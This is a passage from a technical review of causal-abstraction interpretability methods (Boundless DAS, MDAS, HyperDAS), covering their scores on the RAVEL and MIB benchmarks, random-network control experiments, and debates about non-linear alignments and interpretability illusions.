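where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ mark the ends of the variable's range. The patched coordinate is $m_i$ times the source value plus $1-m_i$ times the base value. Gradient descent can move the ends because the blend is gradual. During training, $\beta$ falls from 50 to 0.1 and the blend sharpens. For the final test, each coordinate is either swapped completely or left alone.

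Wu and colleagues settled on price comparison after trying math, logic and coding problems on several models of the time and finding that the models could not do most of them. The prompt gives a price range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and then an amount, and Alpaca has to say yes only if the amount is within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

They wrote four algorithms for the task, each of which would solve it perfectly:

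- **Left boundary:** check whether the amount is above the lower limit, and do the rest in the final step.
- **Left and right boundary:** check each limit separately, and say yes if the amount passes both checks.
- **Midpoint distance:** find the middle of the range, and say yes if the amount is no further from it than half the range's width.
- **Bracket identity:** store the range as a single variable and compare the amount with it at the end.

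For example, the base input might be $1.50 with a range of $2.50 to $7.50, and the source input $9.50 with a range of $3.50 to $8.50. The correct answer to both is no. The variable "above the lower limit" is true for the source. When that value replaces the base's, the counterfactual label is yes, because $1.50 is below the base's upper limit of $7.50. An edit that only copied the source's answer would fail because it would output no.

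The table gives the best IIA across the layers and token positions that Wu and colleagues tested, next to the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Algorithm | IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 90% | 50% |
| Left and right boundary | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint distance | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket identity | 72% | 60% |

The boundary checks clearly fit better. They score about as high as Alpaca's own accuracy allows, and the best alignments cluster around layer 10 just after the amount, and in later layers at the final token. The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker than it looks in the table, because Wu and colleagues searched only the tokens from the amount onwards, plus one earlier token as a control. If Alpaca stored the midpoint or the range at the tokens where the prompt states the range, and retrieved it from there, the search could have missed it.

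The study is strongest where it tests a frozen alignment on changed prompts. An alignment for the left boundary, trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49, scored 94% on that range and 95% on $2.51 to $5.51. For the model with both boundaries, adding irrelevant opening sentences lowered the IIA from 86% to 83%. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" also gave 83%. In that last test, the alignment failed mainly at the final token in the top layers, where Alpaca seems to combine the result of the check with the word it has to output.

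Such transfer is hard to get by accident. Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on a network of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task. Some alignments still reached an IIA of 69%, close to the 66% expected from always giving the most common answer. On the changed prompts, the IIA fell to 0%.

The researchers did not repeat the test that had revealed word identities in BERT. The results show that a small part of Alpaca's activation, 5% to 10% for each variable, works like a boundary check across many prompts. They do not show whether that part holds the yes-or-no answer or the information needed to compute it.

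### Newer models

More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) compared DAS scores at different points in Llama-3.1-8B to find where it computes an answer. The study gave the model questions such as which month comes six months after August, and tracked three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Before the second half of layer 18, the IIA for each of the two inputs was above 95%. Right after it, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, and the IIA for the answer reached 100%. The model evidently combines the inputs at that point.

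The scores didn't show how Llama computes the answer month. It might count around a circle of 12 months, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Within the months task, both algorithms give the same label for every swap of the answer, so Feucht and colleagues separated them by swapping between tasks. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to output 14, and sometimes 114. Over 60% of these swaps into addition problems gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March. So Llama does ordinary addition first, and what had scored perfectly as "the answer month" at layer 18 was a number that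 later layers still had to convert to a month.

Scores can be low even when the algorithm is familiar. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes using Boundless DAS to search for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic problems. On held-out problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the exact counterfactual answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. Chance is far below 50% because the model has to produce a whole number.

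### What a hand-written algorithm can settle

A low score like the one for the carry may mean that the network doesn't use the variable, stores it somewhere else, or encodes it in a way that no rotation can isolate. It may also mean that gradient descent got stuck. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search doesn't prove that the structure is missing, and that they can test only the algorithms they think of.

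A high score is easier to interpret when it can be compared with the scores of other algorithms. Because the experimenter writes the whole algorithm, it is easy to write several that solve the same task and test them all on the same network. A large gap between their scores, as with hierarchical equality, is better evidence than a single high score, but it still can't show that the highest-scoring algorithm is the only one that fits.

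Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to test alignments exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two arrangements of logic gates both reached an IIA of 100%, and in total they found 159 perfect alignments. Of all the networks they trained for this kind of test, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once tended to have fewer explanations, so the problem may be milder in a language model, but nobody can search one exhaustively to check.

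An advantage of these tasks over questions about cities is that the output often depends on several variables at once, so IIA alone can penalize an edit that swaps too much. In the "and" network, suppose the base input is (0, 0), the source input is (1, 1), and only $V_1$ is swapped. The label is False because $V_2$ is still false, but an edit that carried over the whole hidden layer would output True. If DAS trains only on questions about one attribute of a city, nothing in its loss penalizes such an edit, which is why Huang and colleagues added multi-task DAS (MDAS), which also trains on the other attributes.

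## Benchmark comparisons on facts about entities

Comparing MDAS with older methods requires running all of them on the same network with the same questions. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) for this purpose.

### The entities and the questions

RAVEL covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

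| Entity type | Entities | Question templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 3,552 | 150 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureates | 928 | 100 | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verbs | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical objects | 563 | 60 | biological category, color, size, texture |
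| Occupations | 799 | 50 | duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

The attributes depend on one another to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. A city's time zone narrows down its country without determining it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly related, but both are numbers, so their answers can't be told apart by form. The number of possible answers also varies. Texture has two possible answers and longitude has 317, while each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense.

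Each template prompts for one attribute and leaves a gap for the entity. Some templates are ordinary text, such as "Paris is in the continent of". Others are unfinished entries in JSON, a common format for structured data, because many of the facts may have appeared in that form in the network's training data. Some templates also start with a solved example about another entity. The source input mentions a different entity, either in one of these templates or in a Wikipedia sentence that doesn't prompt for an attribute.

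Huang and colleagues split the data in two ways. The Entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning, and a quarter for testing, with the same templates throughout. The Context split divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same.

Linear probes do much worse on new entities than on new templates. On layer 7 of Llama2-7B, probes recovered every attribute almost perfectly with new templates. With new entities, they got the country right 78% of the time, the latitude 18% of the time and the past tense never. The last result was unavoidable, since a classifier cannot output a past tense that was missing from its training labels. A swap doesn't have this limitation because it copies a value instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. Of the eight kinds of edit that Huang and colleagues compared, four scored higher with new entities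 and four with new templates.

Selecting the entities and templates that Llama2-7B handles well left 2,800 entities. The test sets range from about 4,000 base–source pairs for physical objects in the Entity split to 33,000 for cities in the Context split. Most answers have to match a reference value, but a verb's definition or an occupation's duties can be correctly worded in many ways, so Huang and colleagues checked those answers by hand.

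### Choosing what to swap

All methods in this first comparison edit the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. Llama2 splits "Paris" into pieces, so the edit falls on the final "is". By that point the network has read the whole name, and earlier research suggests that it gathers information about the entity there. The edits are at layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. The methods differ in how they choose the part of the activation to swap:

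- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most. A linear classifier then learns to predict the attribute from these directions, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. The edit swaps the directions that keep a large enough weight.
- The sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation as 16,384 features, most of them inactive at any one time. Huang and colleagues trained one for each entity type on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, and selected features with the same kind of classifier.
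- The adversarial probe finds the subspace whose removal makes the attribute hardest for a linear classifier to recover.
- Differential binary masking (DBM) works with single neurons. It uses gradient descent on counterfactual labels to learn which ones to swap.
- DAS learns a subspace from counterfactual labels. Huang and colleagues save computation by learning only the directions that the edit will swap, instead of a full rotation.
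- MDBM and MDAS are the multi-task versions of the last two, and also train on questions about the other attributes.

The SAE reconstructs an activation only approximately, so passing the activation through it changes the network a little even before any edit. The other methods don't have this disadvantage, because a rotation can be undone exactly.

To write down what MDAS adds, let $p_A(y\mid x,x')$ be the probability that the network gives to answer $y$ on question $x$, after a swap from source input $x'$ in the subspace for attribute $A$. With $n$ attributes and the other symbols as in the score definitions, the loss for one base entity and one source input is

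$$\mathcal{L}(A)=-\log p_A\big(A_{E'}\mid x_A,x'\big)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\log p_A\big(B_E\mid x_B,x'\big).$$

The first term is the DAS loss. The second is the Isolate part, which shrinks as the other attributes become more likely to keep the base entity's values.

The two parts of the training loss have equal weight, as Cause and Isolate do in the Disentangle score. MDAS and MDBM therefore train on a smooth version of the score used to rank them. Testing on held-out entities and templates guards against memorization, but it doesn't remove this advantage over methods trained on other objectives.

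### Results on Llama2-7B

The table gives the results of this 2024 comparison in percent. The Disentangle scores are Huang and colleagues' own averages over the five entity types. The Cause and Isolate scores are averages over the same types, calculated from their detailed results.

| Method | Cause, new entities | Isolate, new entities | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
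| Full swap | – | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 38.3 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An unedited network would score about 48%. On new entities, the SAE and the adversarial probe scored about the same, and PCA scored lower. MDAS scored about 12 points above the unedited network on new entities and 18 points above it on new templates.

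MDAS edits do the least damage, and the method leads the table entirely because of the resulting Isolate score. Its Cause score is about 15 points lower than DAS's on both splits (32.5% against 47.7% on new entities, and 48.2% against 63.5% on new templates). On new entities, about two out of three MDAS edits failed to produce the intended value.

For some attributes, this was clearly a good tradeoff. When editing a city's country, DAS scored 83.8% on Cause and 30.1% on Isolate, while MDAS scored 65.6% and 82.7%. The MDAS edit still changed most of the countries, but it did not change most of the other answers.

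The methods achieved little on verbs. When the target was the past tense of a new verb, MDAS changed almost nothing, scoring 1.2% on Cause and 88.4% on Isolate, while DAS replaced almost the whole verb, scoring 92.0% and 11.9%. One possible reason is that the forms of a verb aren't separate facts in the way a city's language and latitude are. A network that spells "danced" using a representation of the verb "dance" could use the same representation to spell "dances".

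The ranking of the methods depends on the type of entity. On new verbs, DAS beat MDAS 51.8% to 49.5%, and on new physical objects the two scored almost the same. On new templates about Nobel laureates, the adversarial probe beat DAS 60.1% to 46.5%. Each result comes from a single test run, so the 0.2-point gap between the SAE and the adversarial probe is not meaningful.

The low scores for PCA and the SAE could come from the features themselves or from how they were selected. In both cases a classifier selected the features, so they may contain decodable information that the model doesn't use.

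### Size, depth and inseparable pairs

Every method except the full swap has a setting that controls how much of the activation it replaces. Huang and colleagues varied this from about 1% to about 50% of the dimensions. Larger swaps generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Isolate score, as expected, since they are closer to a full swap. MDAS could reach high Disentangle scores with 4% of the dimensions, but for most attributes it did better with 512 (12.5%) or 2,048 (50%) of the 4,096.

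The choice of layer also affects the scores. Huang and colleagues trained MDAS for the country attribute at different layers, and the subspaces from early layers did not work on new cities. From layer 8 the Cause score was fairly high, and the Isolate score rose from about 50% at layer 8 to about 80% at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. They conclude that the network gradually separates a city's attributes as it processes the name.

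The Isolate score could also rise with depth because information from the city's name may already have reached later tokens, so an edit to the name comes too late to affect them. But that would also lower the Cause score, and at layer 16 the country edit still worked on about two-thirds of new cities. Gradual separation therefore seems the better explanation, at least up to that layer.

Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. With DAS, editing any attribute of a city also tended to change its continent and time zone. For example, editing the subspace for the continent changed the time zone 62% of the time. This is partly because the names of time zones, such as "Asia/Shanghai", usually begin with a continent. MDAS removed most of these side effects.

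It could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Editing one attribute in either pair kept changing the other. Huang and colleagues found the same pairs difficult for all five methods that train on attribute or counterfactual labels, even though their objectives differ. Language and continent, by contrast, could be separated.

This agreement is some evidence that the difficulty comes from the network, because a quirk of one training method would not show up in the others. But all five methods edited one token at one layer and swapped either single neurons or a linear subspace. The network could still represent country and language separately across several tokens, or in a form that such a swap cannot isolate.

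### HyperDAS: letting a network choose the location

The next large gain came from relaxing the choice of token. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to decide where the edit should go and which subspace it should swap. The network under study was Llama3-8B, whose weights stayed fixed. An edit works as follows:

1. The hypernetwork reads a description of the target, such as "the country of a city". It also reads the activations that Llama3-8B computes on the base and source inputs.
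2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token. For the base input "Vienna is in" and the source input "I love Paris", it should pair "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. It takes a 128-dimensional subspace and reflects it in a direction that depends on the description, so that each attribute gets a subspace of its own.
4. It swaps that subspace between the paired tokens, and Llama3-8B finishes its run.

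Sun and colleagues compared HyperDAS with MDAS, which still edited the last token of the name. For each method they used the best layer between 10 and 15. These are the results in percent, with a separate HyperDAS for each entity type:

| Entity type | MDAS Cause | MDAS Isolate | HyperDAS Cause | HyperDAS Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 93.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 56.0 | 93.5 | 55.4 | 95.1 |
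| Occupations | 50.7 | 88.1 | 50.4 | 99.1 |
| Physical objects | 85.0 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| Verbs | 74.3 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 98.9 |

The average Disentangle score was 84.7% for HyperDAS and 76.0% for MDAS. A single HyperDAS trained on all five entity types scored 80.7%. Cities and verbs account for most of the gain over MDAS. For Nobel laureates and occupations, HyperDAS changed the target no more often than MDAS. When the target was the country of a city, HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation per round of training as MDAS.

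### Guarding against a search that is too powerful

Sun and colleagues found during training that a hypernetwork that receives both prompts can score well without locating anything. It can compare the target attribute with the one the base prompt asks for, and make an edit only if they match. For example, it can make no edit when the target is the latitude but the base prompt asks for the country. In the extreme case, an edit that swaps everything when the two match, and nothing otherwise, would get nearly perfect Cause and Isolate scores. Such an edit combines the two trivial edits, and the Disentangle score could not distinguish it from real separation.

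Sun and colleagues block this shortcut by hiding part of the base prompt from the hypernetwork. In "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", they mask everything from the mention of the attribute onwards. The hypernetwork then has to select an edit for latitude without the words that show whether the prompt is about latitude.

As a second safeguard, the test pairs base and source tokens one-to-one. During training, a base token can be replaced by a weighted blend of several source tokens, because gradient descent requires choices that change gradually. An extra penalty in the loss prepares the hypernetwork for one-to-one pairing.

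Sun and colleagues tried three penalty strengths for the occupation attribute. With blending allowed, all three versions had a Disentangle score of about 94%. Without a penalty, the hypernetwork copied the last token of the source name into most of the tokens of the base prompt, and the edits no longer worked well once the pairing had to be one-to-one. With too strong a penalty, it blended all the activations and failed completely under one-to-one pairing. The hypernetwork could therefore score about 94% without finding a definite location for the attribute.

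HyperDAS also restricts each edit to a linear subspace. When it could instead swap whole activations for cities, its Cause score fell to 0.8% and its Isolate score rose to 97.4%, apparently because the hypernetwork had learned that making no swap was safest.

If a piece of information has a location, the place to read it from and the place to write it to should be the same. The standard version of HyperDAS can use different places. For city names of three tokens, it usually read from the last token of the source name but wrote to the second-to-last token of the base name. A symmetric version of HyperDAS used the last token for both.

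For cities, the Disentangle score was slightly higher with symmetry (83.9% against 82.4%). For verbs, the Cause score dropped from 93.0% to 42.3%, and the average over all types fell to 76.9%, less than a point above MDAS. So most of the average gain over MDAS depends on reading in one place and writing in another. Such an edit can change the output effectively, but it is weaker evidence about where the network keeps the attribute.

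The locations HyperDAS chose also varied with depth. In the middle layers, it mostly wrote to the entity's name, which fits the assumption behind the earlier tests. At layer 29, it often chose punctuation in the JSON prompts. The scores don't show whether information really travels through that punctuation late in the network or whether it is just a convenient place to influence the answer.

HyperDAS learned very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude, which does match the earlier results on Llama2-7B. The pair was therefore hard to tell apart in two different models, using different search methods.

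### MIB: fewer attributes and newer networks

For MIB, Mueller and colleagues kept only the country, continent and language of cities, and tested Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They used the pooled IIA described earlier, on which an edit that changes nothing scores 50% or somewhat more. They searched every layer at the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt.

DAS refers to a slightly different method here. Mueller and colleagues take the training labels from the causal model described earlier, which covers questions about all three attributes. Their DAS therefore also learns to leave the other attributes unchanged, which makes it closer to MDAS than to the DAS in the first comparison.

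They also made the comparison fairer to PCA and SAE features by selecting the features with a mask trained on counterfactual labels instead of with a classifier. The SAEs came from two large public collections, GemmaScope and LlamaScope, and each edit added back the part of the base activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The table gives the IIA in percent at the best layer.

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
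|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Masked neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Masked PCA | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Masked SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Full swap | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

DAS came first in every column. SAE features did no better overall than plain neurons, and for the language attribute in Llama they only equalled a full swap. The classifier could have explained the weak SAE results in the first comparison, but not here, because the selection now used counterfactual labels. Other SAEs might still do better, or some of the useful information may have been in the part that the SAEs failed to reconstruct, which always kept its base value.

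DAS sometimes beat single neurons by only a small margin, such as 2 points for country in Gemma and 3 points for continent in Llama. It also did much better on continent than on country or language. That fits the earlier difficulty with these two attributes, because in MIB each is one of only two checks on the other.

Mueller and colleagues also show that scores for the country attribute in Gemma depend on the kind of source input. DAS reached a high IIA in layers 18 and 19 when the source was a question about another attribute. With Wikipedia sentences as sources, the pattern across layers was similar but scores were generally lower, and DAS found its clearest signal in the middle layers, at the last token of the city's name. A full swap stayed around or below 50% at both tokens.

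The Wikipedia sentences are a harder test because they don't prompt the network for any fact about the city. When the network reads "People in Tokyo speak", it gathers information about Tokyo to produce an answer, and some of that information may concern the country. At the end of an encyclopedia sentence, it may instead be about to write something unrelated. The sentence also has no prompted answer that an edit could carry over and that might match the expected one by coincidence. MIB's overall scores average the two kinds of source, so they don't show this difference.

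More recent methods have started to approach DAS's scores without learning their features from counterfactual labels. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that groups activations into regions, each with its own local directions. Its features scored higher on MIB than other unsupervised features and were often competitive with supervised ones, although they were still selected by a mask trained on the benchmark's labels. Muratore and Mathis report that a method that takes its expected answers from the unedited network performs about as well as supervised alignment, given the same amount of data and training.

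### Non-linear methods in the shared task

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the part of the competition that includes RAVEL. The team submitted two extensions of DAS. One adds a small neural network during training to mix the features non-linearly. The other only passes the features through a function that squashes large values.

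Both beat DAS on Llama-3.1 by a wide margin. At the best layer, in percent:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with squashing function | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| DAS with added network | 89 | 78 | 79 |

The simpler extension did as well as the more powerful one, so the gain did not require the added network. The team used that network only in training, so it could influence which features the method learned but could not supply answers during the test.

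Arad and colleagues nevertheless ask for more checks before anyone concludes that these features are variables the network uses. They worry that a flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. They cite Sutter and colleagues, whose non-linear alignments fitted equally well at layers where linear ones had failed, so a good fit gave little evidence of where the information was.

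### Which numbers are comparable

The same method can have very different scores in these studies. MDAS has a Disentangle score of 60.1% or 65.6% on Llama2-7B and 76.0% on Llama3-8B, but this doesn't show that the newer network separates its attributes better. Several other things changed at the same time:

| | First RAVEL comparison | HyperDAS comparison | MIB and shared task |
|---|---|---|---|
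| Network | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Attributes | 23, across five entity types | 20, across five entity types | 3, cities only |
| Layer | 16 for cities, 7 for the rest | best of 10 to 15 | best of all layers |
| Token | last of the name | last of the name, or chosen by HyperDAS | last of the name or last of the prompt |
| Score | Disentangle | Disentangle | IIA, half on the edited attribute |

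The missing attributes alone could matter a lot. Sun and colleagues list only the past tense and the third-person singular for verbs, leaving out the definition and pronunciation, so the Isolate score for the past tense depends on one other attribute instead of three. Their test also uses new templates with mostly familiar entities, which makes it more like the Context split than the Entity split.

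Other studies keep the names of the scores but make further changes. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) applies Cause, Isolate and Disentangle to questions about how categories relate. It accepts any of several correct wordings, keeps only prompts that the unedited network answers correctly, and averages within groups of examples before averaging across groups. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trains MDAS for the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B, but samples questions about the language five times as often as questions about other attributes, which shifts the balance towards Cause. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes a separate version of RAVEL for sparse autoencoders, in which probes are used to select the features.

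### What a ranking says about the network

In one of these comparisons, a high score is evidence about the network as well as the method. If an edit to one subspace changes the country of unfamiliar cities and rarely affects their other attributes, then the later layers respond to that subspace roughly as the causal model predicts. The method had to find this subspace, but it could not have done so if no such subspace existed. This reasoning is most convincing for simple edits, which use the same linear subspace for every input, at a location the researcher chose in advance.

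A low score is much harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues hoped that failures to separate two attributes would reveal how a network organizes its knowledge, but later results suggest caution. On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS raised the Disentangle score for cities from 66.9% to 82.4%, and on Llama-3.1 the shared task raised the IIA for the country from 64% to 79%. The network itself did not change in either case. If the new edits are sound, much of the apparent entanglement came from limitations of the search.

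The ranking of the methods is also weak evidence of how a network stores facts. DAS beats single neurons, which suggests that the relevant directions don't line up neatly with neurons, but this doesn't show that the network's unit of storage is a linear subspace. DAS learns its features from the same labels that the test uses, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct activations and may divide them accurately into features that don't match "country" or "language".

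The shared task gained 15 points on the country, perhaps because the squashing function helped DAS find a variable already in the model. The extra flexibility may instead have let DAS build an edit that produces the right answers in some other way. Either would raise the score by the same amount, so telling them apart requires a case where the variable is known to be absent and a trustworthy method should fail.

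## Control experiments: high scores without a correct explanation

A network with random weights has learned no task, so it can't be computing the variables of an algorithm that solves one. If a search for an alignment still reaches a high IIA on such a network, the search must be producing the right answers. Sutter and colleagues ran this control with non-linear alignments and proved that, if the alignment is unrestricted, some alignment gives a perfect score for almost any network and any algorithm.

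### Why an unrestricted alignment always fits

DAS rotates an activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. Sutter and colleagues let any invertible function $\phi$ take the place of the rotation:

$$\tilde h=\phi^{-1}\big[(I-P_k)\,\phi(h_b)+P_k\,\phi(h_s)\big]$$

As before, $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source inputs, and $P_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates. By their theorem, there is always some $\phi$ for which the network gives the counterfactual label after every interchange intervention, provided that five assumptions hold:

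- One can number the possible inputs one by one. This is true of text, because every prompt is a finite string.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove this for transformers with random weights, with probability 1 and ignoring rounding.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the order in which the algorithm computes them.
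- The unedited network solves the task.

$\phi$ can act as a lookup table. Suppose the base input is about Paris and the source input is about Tokyo. Their activations differ, so $\phi$ can give each a unique code, half in the swapped coordinates and half in the rest. The swap combines half of Tokyo's code with half of Paris's. No input produces that combination, so $\phi^{-1}$ can map it to any activation, including one from which the upper layers output "Asia". The same method works for every other pair of inputs, because the inputs can be numbered so that each pair has a distinct combined code.

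The trick fails only when the base and the source are the same input, because the swap then changes nothing and $\phi^{-1}$ must return the original activation. The theorem therefore assumes that the network already solves the task.

In an alignment like this, $\phi$ contains the answers and the network only turns activations into words. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can find such a function from limited examples, or that the function would work on new inputs.

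The theorem also concerns functions of a whole layer, whereas RAVEL edits a single token. In "Paris is in the continent of", the edited token, "Paris", comes before the question, so a lookup table can't supply a different activation for each question. The same patched activation has to produce the right answer to every question that might follow. This makes it harder to get a high score without a correct explanation on RAVEL than in the theorem's setting, though it doesn't rule it out.

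### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds these alignments in practice. In one task, indirect object identification, the language model must name the recipient in a sentence. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The high-level causal model has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and the causal model outputs the other person's name.

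Sutter and colleagues edited the middle layer of models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many points in training. For $\phi$ they used a neural network whose layers can be reversed exactly. Pythia models of every size reached an IIA of 100% when their weights were random.

Such a score should be impossible on a fair sample of all pairs. When the base and the source are the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy, and a random network can't reliably predict the recipient. The score can reach 100% only on pairs of different inputs, where the intervention through $\phi$ can change the output. Adding some identical pairs to the test would be an easy way to expose this kind of alignment.

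Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. These two models' scores were lower after training than before.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer $\phi$ had a nearly perfect IIA at every step, including the first, so its IIA could not be used to tell when the model learned the task. One- and two-layer versions of $\phi$ reached a perfect IIA only later in training. The IIA of a linear alignment roughly followed the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end.

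On hierarchical equality, where chance is 50%, the most complex alignments reached an IIA above 80% on a small network with random weights. But when Sutter and colleagues looked for the identity of the first object in a trained network, the IIA stayed near 50% even with a non-linear $\phi$. Their further experiments suggest that the network does encode the identity, but that this $\phi$ was too small to extract it.

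The best defense against these false positives seems to be a test on inputs not seen in training. In the recipient task, the non-linear alignment had a low IIA when the names differed between training and testing, as one would expect of a lookup table with no entries for the new names. The alignments that Wu and colleagues found in a random version of Alpaca similarly fell to 0% on changed prompts. RAVEL's Entity split is a test of this type. A high score on new entities is therefore better evidence than an equally high score on familiar ones.

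### The case for linear alignments

A simple reply to the theorem is to allow only linear alignments, as DAS does. With a rotation $R$, the patched activation becomes

$$\tilde h=h_b+R^{-1}P_kR\,(h_s-h_b).$$

The edit always adds a fixed projection of the difference between the two activations. The new activation can't be chosen separately for each pair of inputs, so the lookup table is no longer possible. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem doesn't apply to linear alignments.

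But this reply relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks store their variables in linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found concepts stored non-linearly. A linear search can miss a variable that a network stores along a curve, while a more flexible search can score well even if the variable isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

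In the Pythia results, the linear score rose as the model learned the task and the eight-layer score didn't, which could be an argument for linearity. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear alignments sometimes had an IIA above the model's own accuracy, so even a linear search may supply part of the answer.

Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex classifier may memorize labels instead of reading them from the activation. They never settled how complex a probe should be. One proposal was to compare a probe's real score with its score on arbitrary labels, and researchers have since tried this with causal abstraction. For the non-linear extensions of DAS in the 2025 shared task, a run on a randomly initialized Llama would be an obvious first control.

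### Edits through an inactive pathway

Linear edits can also have the right effect for a questionable reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) argued that a subspace edit can change the output as intended through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A network with three neurons is enough to show how. It takes a number $x$ and outputs the same number:

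$$h=(x,\;0,\;x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

The first neuron varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would strongly affect the output. In normal use, the number reaches the output only through the third neuron.

Now take 1 as the base input and 3 as the source input. If the edit transfers the number, the output should be 3.

| Part swapped | Patched activation | Output |
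|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First neuron | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The last edit swaps only the sum of the first two neurons. That sum is 1 in the base run and 3 in the source run, so the edit raises each neuron by 1. The first neuron determines the size of the change, and the second passes it on to the output. The result is correct for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100%, just like the third neuron, and gradient descent on the output does not favor either one.

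This edit works even though swapping both neurons completely does nothing. The full swap returns the second neuron to 0, its value in every normal run, which closes the pathway again.

Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in real language models, on indirect object identification and factual recall. But for indirect object identification, they also gave an example of a subspace that they considered genuine, because earlier work on the model's internal circuit had pointed to the same place. They advised looking for such evidence before trusting a subspace.

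In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their edits.

The three-neuron network supports the first of these objections. Raising the third neuron by 1 is the same as making two changes at right angles to each other:

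$$(0,0,1)=\big(\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\big)+\big(-\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\big)$$

The first change doesn't affect the output, since $2\times(-\tfrac13)+\tfrac23=0$. The second change is along a direction in which the network's activations never vary, since $-\tfrac13x+\tfrac13x=0$ for every input. So the edit to the third neuron, which seemed genuine, also combines a direction that doesn't affect the output with an inactive one. Swapping the whole plane that contains these two directions has no effect on the output, just like swapping the first two neurons.

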